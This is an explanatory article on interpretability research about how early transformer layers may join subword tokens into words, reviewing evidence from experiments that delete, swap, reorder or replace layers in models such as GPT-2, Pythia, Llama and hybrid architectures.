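# Detokenization in early transformer layers: the evidence from deleting and swapping layers

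## Tokens, layers and the idea of detokenization

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Some tokens are whole words, but many are only pieces of words. In detokenization, the model reverses this step by joining neighbouring tokens into a single representation of the word or name they form. Researchers who study how language models work internally mostly place detokenization in the early layers.

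Part of the evidence for detokenization comes from skipping a layer of a trained model or swapping the order of two layers. Predictions usually get only slightly worse when the layers are in the middle of the model, but much worse when they are at the very start. This would be expected if the first layers assemble words and all later layers depend on the result. However, several other accounts of the first layers predict the same pattern, so it does not establish how deep into the model the raw tokens still matter.

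### From text to vectors

A tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed before the model is trained. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry until the vocabulary reaches its intended size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces that often don't match units of meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama 2 splits into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` (the underscore stands for a preceding space). None of these pieces means north or east. Capitalization can also change the split, and "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter but four without one.

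Llama 2 has about 32,000 vocabulary entries and its successor, Llama 3, has 128,000, so Llama 3 splits fewer words into multiple tokens. But no vocabulary could hold every name and phrase. For example, "Neil Young" is made up of ordinary parts, neither of which identifies the singer by itself.

The model receives each token as a number, its place in the vocabulary, which is the token's identity. A table called the embedding matrix turns this number into a vector, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vector for `ort` is the same whatever word surrounds it. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, adds a second vector for the token's position in the text, so the input at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's vector and $p_i$ is the position's. Llama and Pythia, a suite of open models built for research, introduce position later,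 inside attention. In either case, the model starts with four vectors for "northeastern", each looked up independently of the others, and no single vector represents the whole word.

### Inside a layer

The embedding vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32. Interpretability researchers commonly number them from 0, so layer 1 is the second block. Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each component adds its output to the vectors it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the paper's terms, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies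 the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a result back. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention is the component that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. For position $i$, each head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$; the weights add up to one. The head then contributes

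$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The weights themselves come from comparing a "query" vector, computed from $x_i$, with a "key" vector, computed from $x_j$.

The MLP applies $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ to each position separately, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of the middle vector, $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$, are its neurons, and a neuron "fires" when its entry is large. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) notes that tokens interact only in attention.

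When a word is split into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, the MLP at `astern` cannot use the earlier pieces until attention has carried information over from their positions. Because attention in these models reaches only the current and earlier positions, the vector at `_n` can never contain anything about `astern`. The last piece is therefore the first position where the whole word could be represented, which is why nearly all experiments on detokenization examine that position. The same is true of names. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model that has processed only as far as "Space" cannot yet add anything about Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" instead of "Needle".

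Model families differ in how they order the two components within a layer. GPT-2 and Llama run them in sequence:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

Pythia runs them in parallel:

$$x'' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Both formulas omit the normalization that rescales the vector before each component. The parallel form is used for efficiency. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on another model that uses it, cites a 15% gain in training throughput observed with an earlier codebase, with comparable loss early in training. *Pythia* (2023) also cites better efficiency, with no harm to performance.

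The choice affects what one layer can do for a split word. In the sequential form, the MLP in layer 0 can combine `astern` with what attention has just fetched. In the parallel form, that MLP receives only `astern`, and the fetched material cannot reach an MLP before layer 1. One layer is therefore a slightly different unit of depth in GPT-2 and in Pythia, so a comparison between them that depends on a single layer calls for some caution.

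After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. A second step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Deleting, swapping and measuring

The debate centres on two interventions, layer deletion and layer swapping. If $f_\ell(x)$ is everything layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, then normally $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$. Layer deletion sets $f_\ell$ to zero, so layer $\ell+1$ receives $x_\ell$ unchanged. Researchers also call this zero ablation, to distinguish it from mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average. A layer swap exchanges two neighbouring layers, so that layer $\ell+1$ runs first, on $x_\ell$, and layer $\ell$ runs second, on the result.

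In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) delete and swap layers in trained models without retraining them. Using both is helpful because deletion removes a computation, while a swap keeps both computations and changes only their order, although each layer then works on a kind of input it did not receive in training. Either change at layer $\ell$ also alters the input of every later layer, since they all compute on the residual stream.

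To say how much harm an intervention does, one compares the next-token probabilities of the altered model with those of the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this for the whole distribution. If the original model gives probabilities $p_k$ and the altered model $q_k$, it is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose only three continuations are possible, and the original model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, and they add up to about 0.085 nats. Identical distributions give 0, and there is no upper limit. The order of comparison matters a little: with the altered model in the place of the original, the same numbers give 0.092.

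Top-1 agreement measures only whether the most probable token stays the same. In the example it does, so this measure shows no change. The top token can also change when the divergence is negligible. If the probabilities go from (0.40, 0.38, 0.22) to (0.38, 0.40, 0.22), the divergence is only 0.001 nats. Lad and colleagues report both measures and call top-1 agreement "relative accuracy". That name can mislead, because the measure compares predictions with those of the original model, not with the word that actually followed in the text. Both figures are averages over all positions in a large sample, including split and whole words, so a high divergence alone doesn't show which words were affected.

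The same measures can show what happens when a model fails to join the pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama 2 has as single tokens and fed them to the model in pieces. When they split "advanced" into `_ad` and `vanced`, the model made nearly the same predictions as for the intact word (a KL divergence of 0.05), including sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into `_advance` and `d`, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the `d` as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

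### Where the idea comes from

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the word "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*, which was not a study of deleting layers. They trained models with a modified MLP, whose activation function lets strong neurons suppress weak ones, hoping to make single neurons easier to interpret. When they looked through the neurons of models with 16 to 64 layers, they noticed that early, middle and late neurons tended to have different functions.

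Many early neurons responded to words that span several tokens. One fired on the `ing` of "Trending" when the model read the word as `Trend` and `ing`. Late neurons seemed to do the opposite and split words into tokens, which the paper calls "re-tokenization". One in the last layer fired on `st` and raised the probability of `rag`, apparently to produce "stragglers" one token at a time. Another fired on `n` and raised the probability of `app`, as in "nappies". Neurons in the layers between responded to more abstract features, such as numbers that count people rather than other things.

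This is thin evidence about depth, and the paper presents it as very preliminary. The examples are selected, the paper gives no layer numbers for "early", and nobody intervened on the neurons to see what depended on them. The team interpreted neurons largely from the passages where they fired most strongly. They later added a note expressing pessimism about this method, because it leaves out what a neuron does when it fires weakly. They also report that they had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models, so the observation came from models unlike those people mostly use.

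The term has since narrowed. Elhage and colleagues (2022) used it for any step from raw tokens to something more meaningful. One of their early neurons fired on the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. This requires context but no joining of tokens, since "die" is a single token. Lad and colleagues kept a fairly broad sense, using the term for the first of four proposed stages of processing, in which the model integrates local context into coherent entities. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) mean the combination of subword tokens into a whole-word representation at the word's last token. Busigin and Pinter test for it by checking whether the vector at the last piece of an artificially split word comes to resemble the vector the model computes for the same word unsplit.

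Experiments can check the narrow sense of detokenization most directly. But early layers might also use context in other ways, so evidence that the first layers gather information from nearby tokens does not by itself show that they build words out of it.

### What it means for a layer to "consume" a token

If early layers turn tokens into words, then by some depth the model should have used up, or "consumed", the identity of the original tokens. "Consumed" can mean at least three things, which need not happen at the same layer.

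The weakest claim is that some component *reads* the token's identity, meaning that its output depends on which token stands at a position. Attention in layer 0 does this automatically, because its only input is the embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) computes from GPT-2's weights, without running the model, which tokens have a high affinity for one another in that layer. When the current token is `tarian`, for example, one head has a greater affinity for `Liber` than for any other token. Reading the embedding does not remove it from the residual stream, so a later layer, such as layer 10, may read it again.

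A stronger claim is that the token's identity can no longer be decoded. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to name the token from the vector at a given layer. A probe might succeed at layer 1 but fail at layer 9. Feucht and colleagues found a drop of this sort at the last tokens of split words and names, and called it erasure. Because layers can only add to the residual stream, erasure requires some layer to write a vector that cancels or swamps the old one. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found hints that certain heads and neurons do this. A failed probe doesn't prove that the identity has been erased, since the information may survive in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

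The claim that matters most for the layered picture is that later layers *no longer need* the identity, and observation alone cannot establish this. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece of a word attends strongly to the word's earlier pieces in the first few layers and unusually little after that. This suggests that later layers do not retrieve information from the earlier pieces, but they could still be using a copy of those pieces held at the last position. Testing the claim requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which one copies an internal vector from a run on one word into a run on another and sees which word the rest of the model then follows.

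These can differ in either direction. A probe may still find a token's identity long after the model has stopped using it. The last-layer neuron that fires on `st` and promotes `rag` seems to show that the identity can be needed very late, because a model writing out a word in pieces has to keep track of which piece it has reached. The 2022 examples cannot settle whether that neuron responds to the raw token or to a representation of "stragglers" at that position. Attention patterns and weights are therefore mainly evidence about reading, probes about decodability, and patching about need.

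Layer deletion does not fit neatly into any of the three. Skipping layer 0 removes what that layer would have added to the embedding but leaves the embedding itself intact, so layer 1 still receives every token's full identity. If the predictions then collapse, later layers must have depended on something layer 0 added, but we cannot tell from the collapse whether it represented a word.

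## Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours

Skipping layer 0 made the predictions collapse in every GPT-2 and Pythia model that Lad and colleagues tested, while most later layers can be skipped with little effect. Their paper is the main source for this pattern. The first version, from 2024, covered eleven models, and the 2025 revision for the machine learning conference NeurIPS added five more.

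The sixteen models come from five families: four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion), three of Microsoft's Phi models (1.3 to 2.7 billion), three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion) and two Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion). The main plot of deletions and swaps, which shows the central result, covers only the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The other families appear mainly in the measurements that Lad and colleagues use to interpret that result.

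### The procedure

The researchers tested each model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They ran the whole sample once for each layer, deleting only that layer, and once for each pair of neighbours, swapping only that pair. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also includes a version of the web text that GPT-2 learned from, so unfamiliar text is less likely to be the cause of the damage.

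Deletion and swapping are easier to compare when written side by side. After layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, the residual stream holds

$$\text{deletion of } \ell: \quad x_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell)$$

$$\text{swap of } \ell \text{ and } \ell+1: \quad x_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell) + f_\ell\big(x_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell)\big).$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ and swapping it with layer $\ell+1$ both make layer $\ell+1$ run without layer $\ell$'s output. In the swap, layer $\ell$ still runs, but one step late and on an input that already contains layer $\ell+1$'s contribution. Comparing the two therefore shows whether running layer $\ell$ late is better than not running it.

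Besides KL divergence and top-1 agreement, Lad and colleagues recorded the change in entropy. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely, at about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries like GPT-2's.

### The first layer

Deleting layer 0 or swapping it with layer 1 is catastrophic. The entropy of the model's predictions is very high, meaning that the probability is spread over many tokens. If the model had instead failed by repeating one token with near certainty, the entropy would be very low. Lad and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose the immediate context and also receive vectors unlike those in training. Either problem could flatten the predictions, and the entropy alone doesn't distinguish between them.

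The swap is informative because layer 0 still runs, but running it after layer 1 doesn't prevent the collapse. Layer 1 may be unable to work on bare embeddings, or layer 0 may be unable to work on anything else, including embeddings that layer 1 has altered. The swap can't separate these explanations because it changes the input to both layers. One could separate them by giving both layers the bare embeddings and adding their outputs. If the collapse remained, layer 0's altered input could not be the cause.

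Deleting a layer by setting its output to zero removes both the part of the output that varies between tokens and any part that is nearly the same for every token. Later layers may rely on both. Lad and colleagues chose this method over mean ablation, which would have kept the constant part, so that their deletions would match their swaps. The damage from deleting layer 0 is therefore an upper estimate of the damage from losing only that layer's information about particular tokens.

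### The middle layers

Away from the first and last layers, the models tolerate both deletion and swapping, and swapping two neighbours does less harm than deleting one layer. Lad and colleagues report this for all the models they compare, and note that earlier experiments on vision transformers, which process images, gave similar results. They take this as evidence that some of the model's operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but say this needs more experiments. Swapping two layers that fully commuted would do no damage, so the result by itself supports the weaker conclusion that a middle layer's output is still useful when it arrives one step late.

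They also compared the outputs of attention and the MLP before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Most components' outputs stayed close to normal. In the first half of the model, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was even closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. This suggests that neighbouring MLPs there do overlapping work. About halfway through the model, the overlap fell sharply and the MLPs became more specialized. In the second half, the attention layers' outputs became increasingly unrelated to each other in Pythia but more alike in GPT-2.

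The best-known result from *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* is that models keep 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy after an intervention. This range appears in the abstracts of both the 2024 version and the 2025 conference version, but neither the abstracts nor the body of the paper makes clear which layers it covers. It can't describe layer 0 alone, because intervening there is catastrophic, but it could describe the middle layers alone or an average over all layers. For example, if GPT-2 Small kept 90% of its accuracy when any one of layers 1–11 was deleted and none when layer 0 was deleted, its average would be 82.5%, which is within the range.

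It is also unclear whether the figure measures agreement with the original model or retained accuracy on the text, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the original predicts 50 of 100 tokens correctly, and the altered model changes its top choice at 20 positions, so agreement is 80%. The altered model loses no accuracy if all 20 changes fall where the original was wrong, but it keeps only 30 of the 50 correct predictions, or 60%, if they all fall where the original was right. The figure is a fair summary of how well these models tolerate most single interventions, but it shouldn't be read as the damage from deleting any given layer.

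The revised paper also includes three benchmarks. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA involves predicting a passage's last word, which requires the wider context. Lad and colleagues caption both plots of these scores as layer swaps, so the scores are evidence about reordering layers and don't show how much task performance a model loses when a layer is deleted.

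### The last layer and the difference between families

When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, Pythia's predictions became high-entropy, much as they did at layer 0, while GPT-2's mostly stayed the same. GPT-2 was more robust in general, and Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. OpenAI used it for GPT-2, and it may have forced the model to store information redundantly. The other is that GPT-2 spreads its parameters over more layers. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, or about 31 million per layer counting the embeddings. Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers with about 58 million parameters each, so deleting one removes nearly twice as many parameters.

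The 2024 abstract also reports that models with more layers are more robust, which fits the guess about layer size. But the families differ in other ways, including their training text and whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M would make a better pair because both have 24 layers and they are close in size, though they would still differ in more than dropout. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causes of differences between models.

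### An earlier test on Pythia

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) had already run a simpler version of the deletion experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile. The loss is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

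This agrees with Lad and colleagues about layer 0 and the middle layers, but is hard to reconcile with their finding that the last layer is fragile, especially as both studies include Pythia 6.9B. The choice of measure probably explains little of the disagreement, because the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence if the original model's probabilities matched the true next-token frequencies.

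The type of intervention may explain more, since Lad and colleagues saw the collapse at the top of Pythia after swapping layers. When the last two layers are swapped, the layer that now runs last computes its output from an unfamiliar input, and no later layer can correct that output before it reaches the output matrix. Deleting the last layer adds no such output. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lad and colleagues also found that removing only the MLP did more damage in the final layers of both Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. But a moderate loss there could easily look negligible on a plot scaled to include layer 0.

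Belrose and colleagues point out that the same pattern appears outside language models. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from ResNets, image-recognition networks in which each layer also adds its output to a running total. These networks tolerated most deletions, but their first layer was exceptionally important. Because ResNets don't assemble words, one might expect deleting the first layer to be especially damaging in many networks of this design, whether or not they have to join tokens.

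### Deletions in hybrid models

Some newer models replace part of their attention with mechanisms whose computation grows only in proportion to text length. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, deleted components from two small models of this kind. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use linear attention and the other six use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 layers runs ordinary attention alongside a state space model (SSM), which carries information forward in a compact running summary.

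Each single deletion was scored by the average drop in accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. In Falcon, the most damaging deletion was the SSM in the first layer. In Qwen, it was layer 15, an ordinary attention layer well past the middle, followed by layer 0. Deleting attention layer 3, attention layer 7 or any of several early linear layers also did more damage than most deletions.

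So the first layer is not always the most sensitive, at least on this measure, and the choice of measure probably matters a good deal. Borobia and colleagues put worked examples before each question, five for MMLU and 25 for ARC-Challenge, so a model may have to retrieve information from far back in the prompt. Qwen has only six layers of ordinary attention, and deleting one could hurt this kind of task more than the prediction of ordinary text.

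Their perplexity results are consistent with this. Deleting all six attention layers raised Qwen's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.6 to 625, while deleting the 18 linear layers raised it to 268,337. Both deletions reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance. The linear group is three times as large and includes layer 0, so this is not a fair comparison of the two mechanisms. The results do show that the attention layers can be essential for answering questions while mattering much less for next-token prediction. Layer 15's first place in the ranking is therefore compatible with the GPT-2 and Pythia results, which concern next-token prediction.

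Borobia and colleagues deleted whole layers in Qwen, including the MLP, but removed only the attention or the SSM from a layer in Falcon, so the sizes of the drops in the two models are not comparable. Within Qwen, they found that deleting layers that changed the residual stream more tended to do more damage (a correlation of 0.55). Layer 0's output was about twice as long as the vector it received, compared with an average of about half as long for the other layers.

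Layer 0 also stood out when several layers were removed at once. In five trials, six random layers were deleted from Qwen. The one trial that included layer 0 produced a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is much worse than the original 7.6 but hundreds of times lower than 204,370. Because only one trial removed layer 0, we can't be sure that this layer alone made the difference, though a gap this large is unlikely to be a coincidence.

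The same draws weaken another of their conclusions, that the hybrid tolerates damage better than an ordinary transformer. As a control, they deleted six random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer, and its perplexity rose on average to about 641,000 times its starting value, against about 5,400 times for the hybrid. But nearly all of the hybrid's average comes from a single trial, so the comparison depends heavily on which layers were drawn.

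### One fragile layer or several

Experiments that delete a single layer from an ordinary transformer mostly find that only the loss of the first layer, layer 0, is catastrophic. Belrose and colleagues found no comparable effect at layers 1 to 31 of Pythia 6.9B. Lad and colleagues also single out the first layer in their 2024 account of the results, though the conference abstract refers more loosely to "early" layers. The difference matters for detokenization because, in the 2024 version, Lad and colleagues describe layer 0 as an extension of the embedding and place the joining of tokens immediately after it. If they are right, tokens are mainly joined into words in layers after layer 0, and the model can lose any one of those layers without catastrophic damage.

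That could still be true if several early layers share a function, because the others could partly compensate when one is deleted. Detecting a shared function therefore requires deleting many together. Borobia and colleagues did this in Falcon by deleting all the SSMs or all the attention in one third of the stack at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25%.

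| Removed from Falcon-H1-0.5B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 |
| SSMs, early third | 25.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| SSMs, middle third | 45.4 | 59.2 | 45.7 |
| SSMs, late third | 53.8 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
| Attention, early third | 27.8 | 24.4 | 44.2 |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1 | 55.5 | 41.2 |
| Attention, late third | 55.3 | 65.9 | 49.2 |

The SSM rows don't settle the question, because the early third includes the first layer's SSM, which was the most damaging single deletion. The attention rows are better evidence. Deleting attention from one layer at a time did fairly similar damage throughout the stack, but deleting it from the whole early third lowered MMLU and ARC-Challenge to about chance. Deleting it from the middle third lowered both scores much less. This suggests that several early layers share a function. HellaSwag is an exception,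 as its score fell slightly more when attention was deleted from the middle third. A cleaner test would remove layers 1 to 11 and leave layer 0 in place.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect at a few positions. Suppose one position in ten is the last piece of a split word, and deleting layer 2 raises the KL divergence by 0.5 nats at those positions and nowhere else. The average over all positions would rise by only 0.05 nats, and the model would look robust to the deletion on a plot dominated by the effect of deleting layer 0. To find out whether an apparently dispensable early layer helps assemble words, one would have to measure the damage separately at split and whole words.

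## Reordering, repeating and replacing the middle layers

Researchers often describe a model's middle layers as interchangeable because models tolerate so many changes to them. This can mean that two layers give nearly the same result in either order, or that one layer can do the other's job. Layers whose order hardly matters can still do quite different work, so the middle layers are repeating a single operation only if one can do another's job. The early layers, by contrast, do special work according to the detokenization hypothesis.

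### Why a swap costs less than a deletion

Suppose two neighbouring layers add $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ to the residual stream, and $f$ normally runs first. By the time $g$ runs, $f$ has shifted its input from $x$ to $x+f(x)$. If the shift is small,

$$g(x+f(x)) \approx g(x) + J_g f(x),$$

where the matrix $J_g$, the Jacobian of $g$, describes how strongly $g$'s output responds to small changes in its input. Writing $f$ and $g$ for $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, the stream after both layers is approximately

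$$\text{normal order:}\quad x + f + g + J_g f$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad x + f + g + J_f\, g$$

$$f \text{ deleted:}\quad x + g.$$

The swap therefore changes the stream by $J_g f - J_f\, g$, while the deletion changes it by $f + J_g f$. If neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds, the swap leaves the stream almost unchanged, but the deletion still changes it by about $f$.

A stream with only two entries makes this concrete. Let $x=(1,1)$, $f(x)=Ax$ and $g(x)=Bx$, with

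$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&a\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\a&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $f$ adds $a$ times the second entry to the first, and $g$ adds $a$ times the first entry to the second. Starting from (1, 1) with $a=0.1$, the normal order gives (1.1, 1.11), the swapped order gives (1.11, 1.1), and deleting $f$ gives (1, 1.1). The swap is off by about 0.014 and the deletion by about 0.10. With $a=2$, the three results are (3, 7), (7, 3) and (1, 3), so the swap is off by 5.7 and the deletion by 4.5. The two errors are equal at $a=1$. The swap error grows with $a^2$, so order matters little until the updates become large.

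In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) estimated the sensitivity of each layer of GPT-2 Medium, defined as the largest ratio of the change in a layer's output to a small change in its input. The ratio is about 17.7 for layer 0 and 1.8 for layer 1. It then falls gradually to 0.75 at layer 20 and rises to 2.2 at the last layer. Based on these figures, layer order should matter far more at the very start than anywhere else, as the swap experiments found. Layer 0 may be so sensitive partly because embeddings are short vectors. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so a given change disturbs a short vector more than a long one.

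Pythia 410M's sensitivity is about the same as GPT-2 Medium's at layer 0 (15.0), falls to about 1 at layer 12, then climbs to 12.3 at the last layer. This fits the finding that swapping the last two layers broke Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's mostly intact. The factor is only an upper limit, though, because a neighbouring layer may write in a direction that the layer hardly responds to.

Swapping two layers can also have little effect when the layers respond strongly to each other. If $f$ and $g$ are nearly the same function, $J_g f$ and $J_f\, g$ are nearly equal and cancel. Garcia suggests that in some models the two terms may nearly cancel even when the functions differ. A swap that has little effect therefore doesn't show whether the two layers do the same, related or unrelated work.

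*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half, and that skipping them affects later computation and the final prediction much less. Deleting or swapping layers that make small updates changes the model's output little, so the size of the updates explains some of the tolerance beyond the first layers, regardless of what those layers compute.

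### Rearranging a long stretch of layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went beyond neighbouring pairs and rearranged a whole stretch of layers in the middle of a trained model. They widened the stretch from a single layer at the centre until it covered all but the first few and last few layers. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and with BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The Llama results are cleaner, because the standard tests for BERT include some fine-tuning, which gives the model a chance to adapt.

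They tried six treatments. The table lists them from the least harmful to the most harmful.

| Treatment | What happens to the stretch of middle layers |
|---|---|
| Parallel, three passes | All layers run on the same input, and the average of their results goes back in as the next input |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in shuffled order |
| Reversed order | Each layer runs once, last layer first |
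| Parallel, one pass | All layers run on the same input, and the average of their results goes on to the later layers |
| Skipped | None of the layers runs |
| Centre layer repeated | Copies of the centre layer run in place of all the others |

Repeating the centre layer soon reduced scores to the level of guessing, while the other treatments mostly degraded the model gradually as the stretch grew. Running the layers in the wrong order, even backwards, was better than skipping them, so a layer's output must still be useful when its input comes from a quite different depth. This extends the result of Lad and colleagues from neighbouring pairs to long stretches. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, meaning they read and write information in a common form, but do different work.

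They also used cosine similarity to compare the vectors at different depths. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the vectors fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1–3, a large middle group, and the last layer or two. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence that the middle layers share a space, because each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, so vectors at neighbouring depths will be alike unless the update is large. The grouping places a change near layer 3, but the model may not have finished joining tokens there.

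The parallel treatment is harder to interpret than it looks. Sun and colleagues found that feeding the average back several times helped, and that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input. But averaging also weakens every layer. If $M$ layers run on the same input, the average of their results is

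$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x),$$

so each update shrinks to $1/M$ of its size. Running the average $k$ times brings the total back to roughly $k/M$ of what it would be without averaging. That alone would make the best number of passes grow with $M$, whether or not any layer was waiting for another.

Disrupting the order of the layers lowered scores fastest on ARC's science questions and GSM8K's math word problems. Scores fell more slowly on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In one GSM8K answer, the parallel version of Llama set up the right calculation but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on the order of steps within a single pass through the model. Strict scoring probably also contributes to the drop on GSM8K, because one slip in a solution can spoil the answer, while HellaSwag requires only that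 the right ending rank first. But it can't explain the drop on ARC, which is multiple-choice like HellaSwag.

Mistral 7B, whose architecture is close to Llama's, behaved much like Llama 2. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. Garcia measured high sensitivities in the later layers of Pythia 410M, which would explain this result if the larger Pythia has a similar profile.

A middle layer that reads token identity from the residual stream can still read it after being moved, so these experiments do not show that the middle layers have stopped using token identity.

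### Overwriting one layer with another

The same algebra helps explain why repeating the centre layer was worse than skipping the whole stretch. If a copy of $g$ replaces $f$, the stream ends at about $x + 2g + J_g\, g$, and the error is mainly $f-g$. This is close to zero if the two layers make the same update, but if their updates are equally long and unrelated in direction, it is about 1.4 times as long as $f$, so replacing $f$ causes a larger error than deleting it. In the two-entry example with $a=0.1$, the error is 0.13 for replacement, 0.10 for deletion and 0.014 for the swap.

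The problem gets worse over a long stretch of layers. Ten unrelated updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 3.2, while ten identical ones add up to length 10. Sun and colleagues saw something like this in Llama 2 7B when they compared skipping five middle layers with replacing them with repeated copies. Skipping preserved the usual pattern of similarity between depths. With repeated copies, the vectors drifted apart from one layer to the next, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

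Overwriting just one layer with a copy of another is usually much less harmful. In *SHARP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced one MLP at a time in Llama 2 7B with the MLP from the layer before it. Most replacements raised perplexity only slightly on four collections of text, and the exceptions were at the first and last layers. The weights of neighbouring MLPs were very different, so two layers can evidently have similar effects without having similar parameters. Garcia found another example in GPT-2 Medium, where layers 4 and 5 can overwrite each other with little harm, but merging them into one layer by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%.

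Garcia compared overwriting and swapping layers in more than a dozen models. The *replacement* score of a pair is the KL divergence after one layer's weights overwrite the other's, using the higher value of the two directions. The *interchange* score is the KL divergence after the two layers switch positions, which for adjacent layers is an ordinary layer swap.

For GPT-2 Medium, the replacement scores cover all 276 pairs of its 24 layers. Layers 0 and 1 scored 2.60, while every other neighbouring pair scored below 0.10. The best pair, layers 4 and 5, scored 0.036, and nine of the ten best pairs lie within layers 4–8. Layers 1 and 2 can replace each other with little harm, so the layer with no substitute must be layer 0.

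The ranking near the top depends on the text. The scores above come from 100 varied prompts that include code, dialogue and poetry, but with 500 prompts from Wikipedia articles, layers 1 and 2 became the best neighbouring pair. Garcia suggests that varied text demands more of early layers. If GPT-2 Medium joins tokens in layers 1 and 2, replacing one of them with a copy of the other does surprisingly little harm on ordinary prose, at least on average over all positions.

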